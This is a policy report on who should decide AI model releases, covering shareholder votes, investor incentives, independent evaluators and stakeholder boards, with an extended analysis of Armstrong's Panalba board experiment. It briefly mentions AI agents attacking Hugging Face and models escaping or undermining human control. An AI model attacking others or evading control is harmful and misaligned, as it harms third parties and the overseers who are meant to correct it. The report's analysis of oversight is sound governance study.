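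Founders' special shares only partly explain why AI proposals fail. Alphabet has a class of shares with ten votes each, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculates the results without them. Support for giving every share one vote rises from 31% to an estimated 96%, and a majority opposes the company's pay programme. No other outcome changes, so the AI proposals would still have lost.

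Almost all shareholder proposals fail, whatever their subject. Only about 7% of those that came to a vote in 2026 won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Some shareholders who vote against a proposal may share its concern but dislike its wording, or trust managers to deal with the issue. Votes against AI proposals are therefore better evidence that shareholders won't overrule managers than that they want AI released faster.

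Fewer proposals now reach a vote. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues' *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* counted 334 in the season that ended in June 2026, down from 627 two seasons before. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, used to review American companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, but largely stopped for 2026. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*.

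OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, and Anthropic listed too recently to have held an annual meeting with its new ones.

### When investors want caution

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after Amodei announced the six-week training delay on 30 November (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That was a gain of roughly $100 billion at the listing valuation. The rise suggests that investors do not always want speed.

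This was only one morning's trading, and other news may explain the rise. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption could have made the company look more valuable. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. If that was the same delay, buyers had already allowed for much of it. The delay also didn't remove any existing product from the market, and investors might react very differently to the withdrawal of a product that was earning money.

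Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2023. They searched 2.87 million patents to find AI designed to assist people and meet ethical standards. Companies with more of these patents had steadier share prices, after allowing for market-wide movements. The link was stronger where executives owned more of the shares, which suggests that paying managers in shares does not necessarily make them reckless. But well-run companies may be more likely to file such patents and to have steady share prices. The study also measured inventions, and did not examine how investors respond when an AI system causes harm.

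Investors have a financial reason to pay for safety. Suppose a serious failure would cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by a tenth. A precaution that made this failure one percentage point less likely would be worth $1.5 billion to shareholders. That is most of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which was about $1.8 billion by Mowshowitz's figures, so shareholders could accept quite an expensive precaution. They would feel differently if the precaution delayed Anthropic enough for a rival to overtake it. Most of the valuation reflects expected future profits, and if the delay lowered those expectations by just 1%, shareholders would lose about $15 billion.

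Investors who own shares in several AI companies have less to gain from a race. A fund that owned both firms in the two-company game would lose money if they raced, because one firm's extra sales would come from the other. Large funds hold shares in many competing technology companies, but the votes on AI proposals provide little evidence that these funds use their shares to slow any company down.

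Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies in 2023 for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, and all of them named fear of bad press as a major reason for taking responsible AI seriously. Several kept lists of other companies' failures, which they used to persuade their own managers. They also described a fear of lawsuits, even weak ones, because a court case can expose embarrassing documents. Investors share these worries, and their concerns helped end OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT.

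Publicity and lawsuits work best against harm that people notice quickly and can trace to one company. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people soon knew whose agents they were. If a criminal gets help with a weapon from one of several similar models, investigators may never find out which one. No single company is responsible for the gradual loss of jobs, and an investor who expects to sell next year has little reason to worry about harm that will appear in ten years. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed noticed a similar pattern inside a company, where fairness and privacy got plenty of attention but the effects on workers were "murkier".

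Shareholders have too little financial reason to prevent the largest harms, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage would cost Anthropic's shareholders no more than $1.5 trillion at the listing valuation, and it would make no financial difference to them if the damage were $20 trillion instead. Insurers might have made the company pay for the rest in advance through higher premiums, but Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover it.

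Companies' disclosures follow much the same pattern. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, for which people can already sue, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company mentioned racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts had judged it one of the most severe risks.

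A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The sample also dates from December 2025, when Anthropic was still private, and Anthropic's prospectus is far more candid about risks than most of these documents. Still, investors can't easily press a company about a danger it never mentions. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, and they point to climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. But investors have no unit like tonnes of emissions for comparing how likely models are to escape their developers' control.

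## Why might outsiders make the decision better or worse?

The people whom the worst accidents would hurt have a much stronger reason than shareholders to want caution. But wanting a safe model doesn't make them better at judging whether a model is safe, and a company can listen to its critics and then do what it had already planned. Supporters and opponents of participation disagree mostly about how outsiders would change a release decision and what the drawbacks of including them would be.

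### What outsiders know

A company may release a dangerous model because it doesn't know about the danger. Its staff understand the model better than anyone else, but they don't know every place where people will use it. A hospital's technicians, for instance, know which of their machines run software too old to patch, and therefore which attacks could shut down a ward.

At an American workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued that developers have a much better chance of anticipating harms if they involve communities early. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that the operators of an AI system cannot fully understand how it behaves in the world without hearing from people who have used it, which is a reason to keep listening after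 a release. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Business Leaders* argues that companies that consult widely can foresee harm, win trust and avoid expensive failures, and that the consultation usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions. It concedes that successes get less publicity than failures, which makes the claim hard to check.

Outsiders' knowledge can improve a release only if it reaches the company while the plan can still change. But 80% of the people Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that most outside involvement came in the later stages of development.

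Critics object that most outsiders don't understand AI. Buhmann and Fieseler (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, support public deliberation but take this problem seriously. They distinguish three reasons why a system may be opaque: its developers may hide how it works, lay people may be unable to follow what experts can, or the experts may not understand it either. Access would solve secrecy. Lay people need someone to explain the system to them, and giving them thousands of pages can confuse them further. When even the experts don't understand the system, the company's own staff have less of an advantage, because everyone has to learn by watching what it does. Buhmann and Fieseler therefore want developers to work with experts and non-experts in different venues, instead of expecting one panel to do everything.

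Losing control of AI is one risk that nobody understands well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent" and says no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra worked on the Hugging Face attack investigation conducted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. She wants outside investigators to do original research on such questions as well as check companies' claims.

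To be useful, outsiders may need information that could do damage if they disclosed it. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything about its safety work, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives a few evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. This deals with most of the danger, but it gives the same protection to attack instructions, which are kept private to protect the public, and training methods, which are kept private mainly to protect the company. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that a company should give a reason and a time limit for whatever it withholds.

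Outside review can also make a company's own teams less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that these teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Suppose the company's testers miss 20% of serious flaws and an outside evaluator, working independently, misses 50%. Together they miss 10%. If the testers become less careful and miss 40%, the two together miss 20%, the same share the testers originally missed alone.

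### Knowing about a risk and caring about it

Even a company that knows the risk exactly may choose badly if most of the harm falls on other people. Cotra points out that scientists outside the companies would suffer as much as anyone from a loss of control over AI, but gain far less than employees from faster development. She expects the industry to balance safety and speed very differently if such people take part. Deep Ganguli, who works at Anthropic, argued at the National Academies workshop that decisions about AI models should involve more than a few wealthy private organisations, because the models can affect large parts of society.

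The two-company game shows why knowledge and concern are different remedies. In it, testing costs a company 30 in earnings and cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 2%. An accident would cost the company 150 and other people 2,000.

Suppose the company counts only its own loss of 150 from an accident, its rival is testing, and an outside expert believes that an early release is riskier than the company thinks. The company makes 67 if it tests and 100 − 150p if it releases now, where p is the chance of an accident. It will test only if it believes p is above 22%, so the expert has to persuade it to more than double its estimate. The company would still release if the expert produced alarming evidence that the risk was 20%.

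Now leave the risk at 10%, but let the company give other people's losses a weight, w, between 0 and 1. It waits if the accident losses it avoids, as it counts them, are worth more than the earnings it gives up:

(p − 0.02) × (150 + 2,000w) > 30

At p = 10%, this is true once w exceeds 11.25%, which means the company gives nine dollars of other people's losses about as much weight as one dollar of its own. The company can meet this condition without learning any new facts.

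| Weight on other people's losses | The company waits if the risk of early release is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 11.25% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 3.4% |

The two remedies also strengthen each other. Evidence that the risk is 15% wouldn't stop a company that cares only about itself, but it would stop one that gives outsiders a weight of 5%. Information alone is enough only when the company has badly underestimated the danger.

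Outsiders who only advise have few ways to influence the decision, such as appealing to the managers' consciences or making them fear bad publicity. Outsiders with votes can act on their own concerns, though the other members may outvote them. Outsiders with a veto can block a release that doesn't meet their own threshold, without having to persuade anyone.

Outsiders may also weigh risks and benefits badly. Someone who would bear a model's risks and get nothing from it has the opposite bias to an investor's. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that any small group can represent everyone with a stake in a general-purpose model, since the affected public keeps changing as people find new uses for it. A panel might well include a charity for victims of cybercrime, but it is less likely to include people with a disease that the model would help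 to cure in five years, because most of them don't know that the model would help them.

### Freedom to disagree

Employees who see the danger and care about it may still keep quiet, because the company decides their pay and promotion and their colleagues have worked on the launch for months. Schuett and colleagues think that it is much harder for an internal board to play an adversarial role, and that its members have less protection if they argue for unpopular measures. An external board is more independent, though it takes longer to learn what is going on. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each major decision challenged by someone whose career doesn't depend on it going through.

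This freedom is worth little if the company chooses the outsiders, pays them and can dismiss them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

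Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that risk management standards give little guidance on securing real independence, which is especially difficult in AI because evaluations are expensive and often require privileged access.

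Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into a fund, which an independent body would use to hire the evaluators. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. But she accepted less than full openness herself when METR withheld its prompts and code from the Hugging Face report.

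Both remedies would help, but neither would remove the social ties. People who understand these models well enough to evaluate them are likely to know the people who build them. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude most of the competent evaluators, so getting expert evaluators may require accepting some loss of independence.

### Promises that others can check

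Outsiders might improve decisions even if they never disagree with the company, because they can make it easier to detect a rival that skips its tests. When the two-company game repeats and each company can always tell whether the other has tested, both keep testing if they value the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. If each has only a one in ten chance of catching a rival that skips its tests, the threshold rises to 94%, and few companies are that patient. An evaluator who raised the chance of detection to one in two would lower the threshold to 75%.

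Amodei uses this argument to support placing evaluators inside AI companies, which he considers the key step in making promises about the pace of development verifiable. The companies' own reports can't replace these evaluators. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

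Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about verification. An evaluator can verify that a company ran a particular test or waited six weeks, but companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to make the claims more specific by having each company name the person who can stop a release, give the date when that arrangement began, and publish numbers that someone else can measure. They also want proof that the power to stop a release has been used or tested, or a statement that it hasn't.

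The company may benefit from an evaluator's reputation without changing anything. In the planning research that Cohen and Suzor draw on, officials consulted the public so that they could claim to have considered every side. An AI company could do the same by consulting people after it has chosen a launch date, or by asking them how a chatbot should behave but not whether to release it. Counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them would help expose this. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that number more informative than the number of releases stopped, since a careful company might rarely need to stop one at the last moment.

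A company could also blame the evaluators when something goes wrong. Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility and that evaluators only make its accountability easier to verify. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record who made each decision, who objected and why it overruled them. This record would protect someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not someone who ignored a warning without giving a written reason.

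### A claim to be heard

Some people think outsiders should take part even if it makes no difference to safety. *The Right to AI* bases part of its case on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas, who argued that the public should have input into decisions that affect it. On this view, a company wrongs the hospital's patients if it exposes them to a risk without giving them any say, even if no attack happens.

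*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) judges AI companies by whether people can contest what is done to them, and finds that those affected by a release have no such power. It also states that no institution can make one of these companies delay or withdraw a model, but the US government's order to Anthropic in June showed that at least one could. The people affected still can't do so themselves, and most people affected by American models don't vote in the United States.

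Supporters of this claim disagree about what it requires. Deliberative theorists such as Buhmann and Fieseler want informed discussion in which people give reasons and try to find common ground. Cohen and Suzor also value discussion, but worry that consensus can hide the exclusion of people who disagree. They want the public to be able to challenge a company's decision from outside any forum the company controls. This requires the ability to organise, independent information, and a separation of powers so that the company doesn't judge complaints against itself. For example, a deliberative panel might agree on the conditions for a release, and a nurses' union with no seat on the panel could then use a right of challenge to object to them.

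*Aggregated Individual Reporting* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that democratic consent includes the ability to withdraw it, so people need a way to raise problems together once a model is in use. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) goes much further, calling for paid community bodies and for affected groups to have authority over the thresholds for high-risk deployments.

Outside participation is difficult because a widely used model affects almost everyone, and any large group includes people who want opposite things. A right to be heard therefore can't be a right to get one's way. Taking part is also work. Gloria Washington of Howard University told the National Academies workshop that communities often get a say only after something has harmed them, and then have to spend their own time and money. Elected governments may be better placed than a company's panel to speak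 for the public, though only for their own citizens.

Evidence about results cannot settle this argument. If participation made release decisions slightly worse, someone could still favour it because it is fair, just as people defend jury trials without believing that juries are always right. But fairness justifies giving outsiders a hearing more easily than a veto, because a veto can deprive people who had no say in the decision of something valuable.

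### When caution does harm

Involving outsiders takes time. Partnership on AI advises companies to allow extra time because people outside the industry work at a different pace and need to absorb new information. Governments are even slower, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

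Some delay is avoidable. Evaluators can start during training, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would set time limits for each stage of a dispute. But outsiders with the power to block a release will sometimes block a good one, however quickly they work. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even if his forecast is wrong, delaying a model that would save lives means that some people will die.

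In the two-company game, the extra tests avoid 172 in expected losses. If users would gain more than that from having a company's model sooner, the company should skip the tests. An outsider who looked only at accidents would still stop the company from skipping them.

Wrongly blocking good releases matters more when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose five in every hundred proposed releases are dangerous, and outsiders with a veto stop 90% of those but also 10% of the good ones. They block 4.5 dangerous releases and 9.5 good ones. The veto is worth having if a dangerous release does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one release in a hundred is dangerous, it has to do more than 11 times as much harm. A veto is therefore much easier to justify for models that could help cause a catastrophe than for those that might give bad advice.

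Outsiders with a veto may also become too cautious, because the public would blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but nobody could identify the people who died because they blocked a model that would have saved lives.

Users may also switch to a riskier rival during a delay. For example, a careful company's model might carry a 4% risk today and 2% after more testing, while a rival already sells one with a 10% risk. If harm is proportional to the number of users, and a quarter of the careful company's users leave permanently for the rival, the average risk to its original users is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, the same as if the company had released its model today. If more than a quarter leave, the delay increases the average risk.

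This problem is smaller when the rival is no more dangerous than the model the company held back. If both untested models carry a 10% risk, users who switch to the rival reduce the benefit of the delay but can't make the delay harmful overall. Criminals are a special case, because they will go wherever the safeguards are weakest.

The measures that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for first, such as publishing who can stop a release, don't require anyone to slow down. Cotra thinks that lastingly reducing the risk of losing control will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. Amodei also puts some hope in the "Race to the Top". Common rules would address switching most directly, but any mistake in them would affect every company at once.

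### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If companies mainly lack information, outsiders should change release decisions when they discover something new, and advice alone should have little effect when the company already knows the risk. If companies were found to delay profitable models because advisers with no power to block a release repeated warnings the companies had already heard, that would count against this prediction. It would suggest that managers care more about other people's losses, or about their own reputations, than the game assumes.

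If the main problem is that companies care too little about outsiders, then giving affected people votes should make decisions more cautious even when everyone has the same facts. An experiment with role-playing company boards can test this directly. Making companies pay for more of the damage should have a similar effect. If neither has any effect, lack of concern is probably not the main problem.

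We would expect evaluators whom a company can't dismiss to report serious flaws more often than those it can, after allowing for differences in access and in the models they test. If outsiders mostly make a company's decisions look more legitimate, we would expect them to arrive late and to change the wording of reports more often than the release itself. Vetoes would probably stop more releases than advice does, both dangerous and good. When one company delays a release and its rivals don't, some of its users would probably move to those rivals, with the most harm where the rivals are least careful. If users mostly wait, or if the rivals adopt the same precautions, the case against acting alone is much weaker.

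## What happened when outside representatives sat on experimental boards?

An experimenter can approximate a comparison of decisions made with and without outsiders by giving many groups the same case and varying who sits on each board. Companies' own records don't offer this comparison, because no company makes the same release decision both ways. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (J. Scott Armstrong, 1977) reported such an experiment about a dangerous drug. Armstrong taught marketing at the Wharton School, and is not the Armstrong who modelled the race to the precipice. Between 1972 and 1977, he and 32 other people ran the exercise with 319 groups in ten countries, and most of the groups were students on management courses.

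### A deadly drug with safe substitutes

Each group played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, at an emergency meeting in August 1969. Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba had been on sale for 13 years and brought in about $18 million a year, 12% of the company's American income. Medical scientists estimated that the drug caused 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors sold substitutes that worked as well, cost about the same and had no serious side effects. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, planned to impose one. The players also read that bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products in the long run.

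The groups had seven members and 45 minutes. Each member got a written role, kept it private, and had to act as he or she would in that position. The chairman tried to find a consensus but could settle for a majority vote. Some groups also saw estimates of what each option would cost, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Shareholders | Customers | Employees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Recall the drug at once and destroy it | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
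| b. Stop production but sell existing stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| c. Stop advertising but supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| d. Keep marketing it until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| e. Keep marketing it and fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

The company Upjohn and its drug Panalba were real, but Armstrong invented these figures to make the conflict extreme. Compared with a recall, fighting the ban saves shareholders 16.0 and employees 1.8, while customers lose 33.8 through uncompensated deaths and illness. Armstrong describes the underlying question as whether a manager would kill customers for a million dollars each.

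The table also shows how much weight a board would have to give other people's losses before a recall became its best choice. If it gives the losses of customers and employees less than about 48% of the weight it gives shareholders' losses, its best choice is to fight the ban. Between about 48% and 52%, the best choice is to stop production and sell the remaining stock, and above about 52% it is to recall the drug. Options c and d are never the best choice.

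### What the boards chose

Armstrong compared four kinds of board. The control boards consisted of company executives, a member of the Upjohn family who advised the company, and a shareholder who was a doctor, and they received no instructions about whom to serve. A second set had the same members, but their role sheets mentioned a 1950 resolution that the board's duty was to maximise profits for shareholders. These boards saw only the shareholders' column of the table.

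In the third set, the resolution instead told the same members to consider employees, creditors, shareholders, customers, suppliers, distributors and the local community. In the fourth, Armstrong replaced four of the seven members with representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the local public. Members in both sets saw everyone's losses.

| Board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose b, c or d | Recalled the drug |
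|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

The real Upjohn also fought the ban. It got a judge to issue an injunction against the FDA and used political pressure before it had to withdraw the drug from the American market in March 1970.

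In the experiment, unlike in real release decisions, we can measure influence and improvement separately. The boards with representatives chose very differently from the control boards, so the new arrangement had influence. To estimate the improvement, we can count each middle option as a loss of 30.0, the average of the three. The average loss to everyone was then about 36 with the control boards, 31 with boards that had a duty to all stakeholders, and 29 with boards that had representatives. A recall would have caused a loss of 22, so the boards with representatives avoided about half of the control boards' unnecessary loss.

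They could have avoided all of it, yet about half chose a middle option. Armstrong's results combine options b, c and d, so some of these boards may have picked b, which is defensible within a narrow range. But a board that chose c or d cannot have been minimising losses at any consistent weight. It was more likely compromising between members who disagreed.

Of 71 academics, managers and students who read about the case but took no part in the exercise, 97% called Upjohn's decision to fight the ban socially irresponsible, and 2% said they would have made it as chairman. Armstrong concluded that the role of director leads people to do things they would otherwise condemn. That is plausible, but being asked whether Upjohn had acted responsibly also invited these readers to judge it morally, whereas the boards thought they were doing an exercise in crisis management. The gap between the readers'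 2% and the control boards' 79% probably reflects that difference as well as the role.

### Figures without a duty, and a duty without figures

Armstrong had expected boards to behave more responsibly if they saw customers' losses under each option. He tested this within the control condition by showing 30 boards only the shareholders' losses and 24 everyone's losses. The boards that saw everyone's losses behaved slightly less responsibly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

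Armstrong also reports that neither the wider duty nor the full loss table reduced irresponsible choices on its own, but the two together did. He compares this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About a third stopped when they could hear the victim, and about two-thirds when the victim was in the same room. In a related experiment, this kind of feedback had the greatest effect on people who felt responsible for the victim's safety. Armstrong thinks a loss table works the same way, because directors act on harm to customers once they regard customers as their responsibility.

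The evidence is stronger for one half of this claim than for the other. If the 24 control boards with the full table fought the ban at least as often as control boards in general, then among boards with the same figures, adding the wider duty cut the share that fought it from around 79% to 23%, a very large effect. But Armstrong gives no numbers for boards that had the wider duty without the figures. His results tables cover 214 of the 319 groups, and he does not say what the other 105 chose. Readers therefore cannot check his claim that a duty achieves nothing by itself.

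The finding about information also applies only to harm the players already knew about. Every board knew from the background sheet that Panalba killed 14 to 22 people a year and that scientists unanimously wanted it banned. The full table put a price on that harm. It changed nothing, which fits the argument that information has little effect on a company that gives no weight to other people's losses. But Armstrong did not test the effect of new facts, such as an outside evaluator's discovery of a flaw the company had missed.

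### Was it the seat or the duty?

The boards with representatives differed from the control boards in several ways. Three members of the control board favored Panalba: the doctor who prescribed it, a vice president, and the vice chairman, who had been president when Upjohn launched it. Only the doctor also sat on the board with representatives. The four new members owned no shares, while the executives and family adviser they replaced included several large shareholders. The role sheets also told the consumer and public representatives that newspapers reported their decisions, so they had a reputation to protect.

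Armstrong's design can't show whether fewer boards fought the ban because someone spoke for patients, because two of the drug's supporters had been removed, or because members had to answer to the press. He reports each group's final choice but not how members argued or voted, so we can't tell whether the consumer representatives changed anyone's mind.

Nor were the new members a bloc in favour of a recall. The consumer representative's role sheet described the evidence against Panalba as fair. The employee representative's constituents stood to lose about 200 of Upjohn's 5,000 jobs. The suppliers' representative had little reason to care either way, and the public representative had not been able to think of any major effect on the community. Only one member in seven spoke for the people whom the drug was killing. (The employee representative would not count as an outside stakeholder.)

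The boards with a wider duty provide the best check on this. They had no outside members and kept every supporter of the drug and every shareholding, but they fought the ban almost exactly as rarely as the boards with representatives. Most of the improvement therefore did not require changing the membership. After the exercise, some of the players rated their own behaviour on a scale from −2 (serving shareholders) to +2 (serving all stakeholders). The average was −0.4 on control boards, +0.5 on boards with a wider duty and +0.6 on boards with representatives.

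Representatives may still have helped. With them, 17 of 59 groups recalled the drug, compared with 7 of 57 under the wider duty. Armstrong found no significant difference between the two versions, and a standard test across all three levels of irresponsibility also shows none. For recalls alone, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. But that result is weaker than it seems, because the largest difference in a table will often pass such a test by chance. The samples are also too small to show that the two versions are equal. Even for the share of groups that fought the ban, which was nearly identical in the two versions, the true difference could be about 15 percentage points in either direction.

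A company might therefore get much of the benefit seen in this experiment by giving its existing directors an explicit duty and a table of who would be harmed. But Armstrong's groups voted within minutes of receiving the resolution, and none of their members owned real shares. A real board could adopt such a resolution and forget it by the next quarter. An outside member could remind the board of it, but Armstrong's experiment could not test whether that matters because each group met only once.

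### Would real directors behave like this?

Armstrong used whichever classes he could get. Only 55 of the 319 groups came from executive training programmes, and 275 came from the United States or Sweden. He found no significant differences by nationality or age, but the subgroups were small. He ran different versions of the case in the same session, which makes it less likely that results differed because one version had kinder players. However, he does not describe how he assigned groups to versions.

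Players may also have tried to do what they thought the organiser wanted. In a follow-up with 32 members of control boards, about 90% did not guess that the study concerned social irresponsibility. Players in the other versions could probably guess more easily. A player who received a resolution about customers' interests, along with an estimate of $33.8 million in harm to customers, had a strong hint about the expected answer.

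Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, tested a similar idea on 34 directors of America's 200 largest companies, who had served on an average of six boards. They read about a plastics manufacturer that released two equally dangerous toxins, only one of which the government regulated. Cutting emissions of the unregulated one would protect people's health but substantially reduce annual profits. Two of the 17 directors who answered as members of the company's board voted to make the cut, compared with 14 of the 17 who answered as partners in a private firm.

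Almost all the directors in the first group explained that their main legal duty was to shareholders. Many said the harm upset them. They seem to have thought the law was stricter than it is, but even mistaken beliefs about the law affect how directors vote.

Rose's experiment is evidence that the Panalba result isn't limited to students, and it supports the idea that a duty can matter more than personal ethics or knowledge of the harm. But the directors voted alone on an imaginary case, and partners would have been giving up their own money instead of other people's. Only eight of the 17 "partners" expected most other partners to vote for the cut, so some of the 14 who voted for it may have given the answer that made them look good. The experiment had no outside representatives. One director, while acting as a board member, voted for protection in both of Rose's cases, the toxin and an ancient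 forest. His job on two real boards was to tell the other directors how their decisions would affect society and the environment.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors already have a wider duty. Both experiments suggest that this duty may affect directors' decisions even though outsiders cannot enforce it, because directors who think they are allowed to protect outsiders may do so. The effect would probably be larger if staff had to include an estimate of the harm to outsiders in every release proposal, like the one in Armstrong's table.

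Armstrong later defended role-playing as a way to predict decisions. Armstrong (2001) reviewed the evidence in *Role Playing* and found that role-players correctly predicted the outcome of five real situations 56% of the time, compared with 16% for experts using unaided judgement. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) included Panalba as one of six real conflicts. Averaged across the six, role-players matched the actual decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people using unaided judgement. The game theorists did better than the role-players only on Panalba, perhaps because the company's financial interest was so obvious.

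These results support Armstrong's control condition, which resembled Upjohn's actual board. They are much weaker evidence about the version with representatives, because Upjohn never had such a board. A role-play can predict what an existing board will do and still exaggerate how much a new kind of member would change it. Armstrong also warns that role-playing works best for conflicts between two parties and is harder to match to reality when there are many. His example is a university's mock party conventions, which predicted presidential candidates no better than opinion polls did. A board whose members represent five groups is closer to a convention than to a negotiation between two sides.

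### What came after the experiment

Green's study reused the case but tested forecasting methods, so it did not check whether representatives change decisions. The research database IDEAS lists more than 40 works that cite *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, and none has a title that mentions a replication. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, since a replication could appear inside a paper on something else. Until one turns up, the comparison between imposing a duty and giving outside representatives a seat depends on a single researcher's materials from the 1970s.

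Armstrong's later recommendations were closer to the wider duty than to board seats. In *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies*, Armstrong and Green (2012) recommend codes of ethics that require companies to treat stakeholders fairly while pursuing long-term profit. They consider management support important for making such codes work, along with "stakeholder accounting", which reports how decisions affect each group. They oppose laws that force companies to be socially responsible unless someone can show that the benefits justify the loss of freedom. In their view, such laws distort the use of resources and can make irresponsible decisions more likely.

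Business readers had raised more basic objections when *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) presented the case in the magazine *Directors and Boards*. The head of the manufacturer Toro declined to choose an option, saying that a manager would need far more information. A lawyer, Dennis Livadas, defended the decision to fight the ban. He thought directors should pursue profit while the government protects the public, and that neither could do the other's job. An official at a cancer centre favoured a recall, but noted that readers couldn't judge the risk without knowing how many people took the drug. He added that the choice would be much harder if the drug had no substitute or was the company's only source of profit.

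Upjohn disputed the facts. It told Armstrong that laboratory experiments had since shown that the combination prevented resistance in some microorganisms better than either ingredient alone. About thirty countries had approved the drug, and the company said it would fight again "because FDA was wrong". Upjohn had an obvious interest in saying so, and laboratory results do not prove that patients benefited. But its reply shows that Upjohn's real directors could tell themselves the drug was neither deadly nor unnecessary, although Armstrong had presented both points to his players as settled.

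### From Panalba to an AI release

An AI company's directors face the same basic conflict when a release would earn money for shareholders and endanger others. They also work in a group, under time pressure, with colleagues who have spent years on the product. The two decisions differ a great deal in other respects.

| | Panalba | Release of a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Deaths already counted, experts unanimous | Often a forecast, with experts divided |
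| Cost to users of holding back | Almost none, because safe substitutes exist | Possibly large, in medicine, security or ordinary work |
| People harmed | The company's customers | Often people who never used the product |
| Product | On sale for 13 years | Usually new to the public |
| Regulator | About to impose a ban | Usually none with a ban ready |
| Rivals | Safer | Safer, equally dangerous or more dangerous |

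Disputed risk is the most important difference. Suppose Upjohn's board had thought that the scientists might be wrong and Panalba might be harmless. A recall would still cost 22.0 in total. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders and employees 4.2, and would cost customers another 33.8 if the scientists were right. A board that cared equally about everyone should have fought the ban if it thought the scientists had less than about a 53% chance of being right. Two boards with the same values could therefore make opposite choices because they read the evidence differently. Adding someone who cares more about patients would not settle that disagreement, though an independent expert might.

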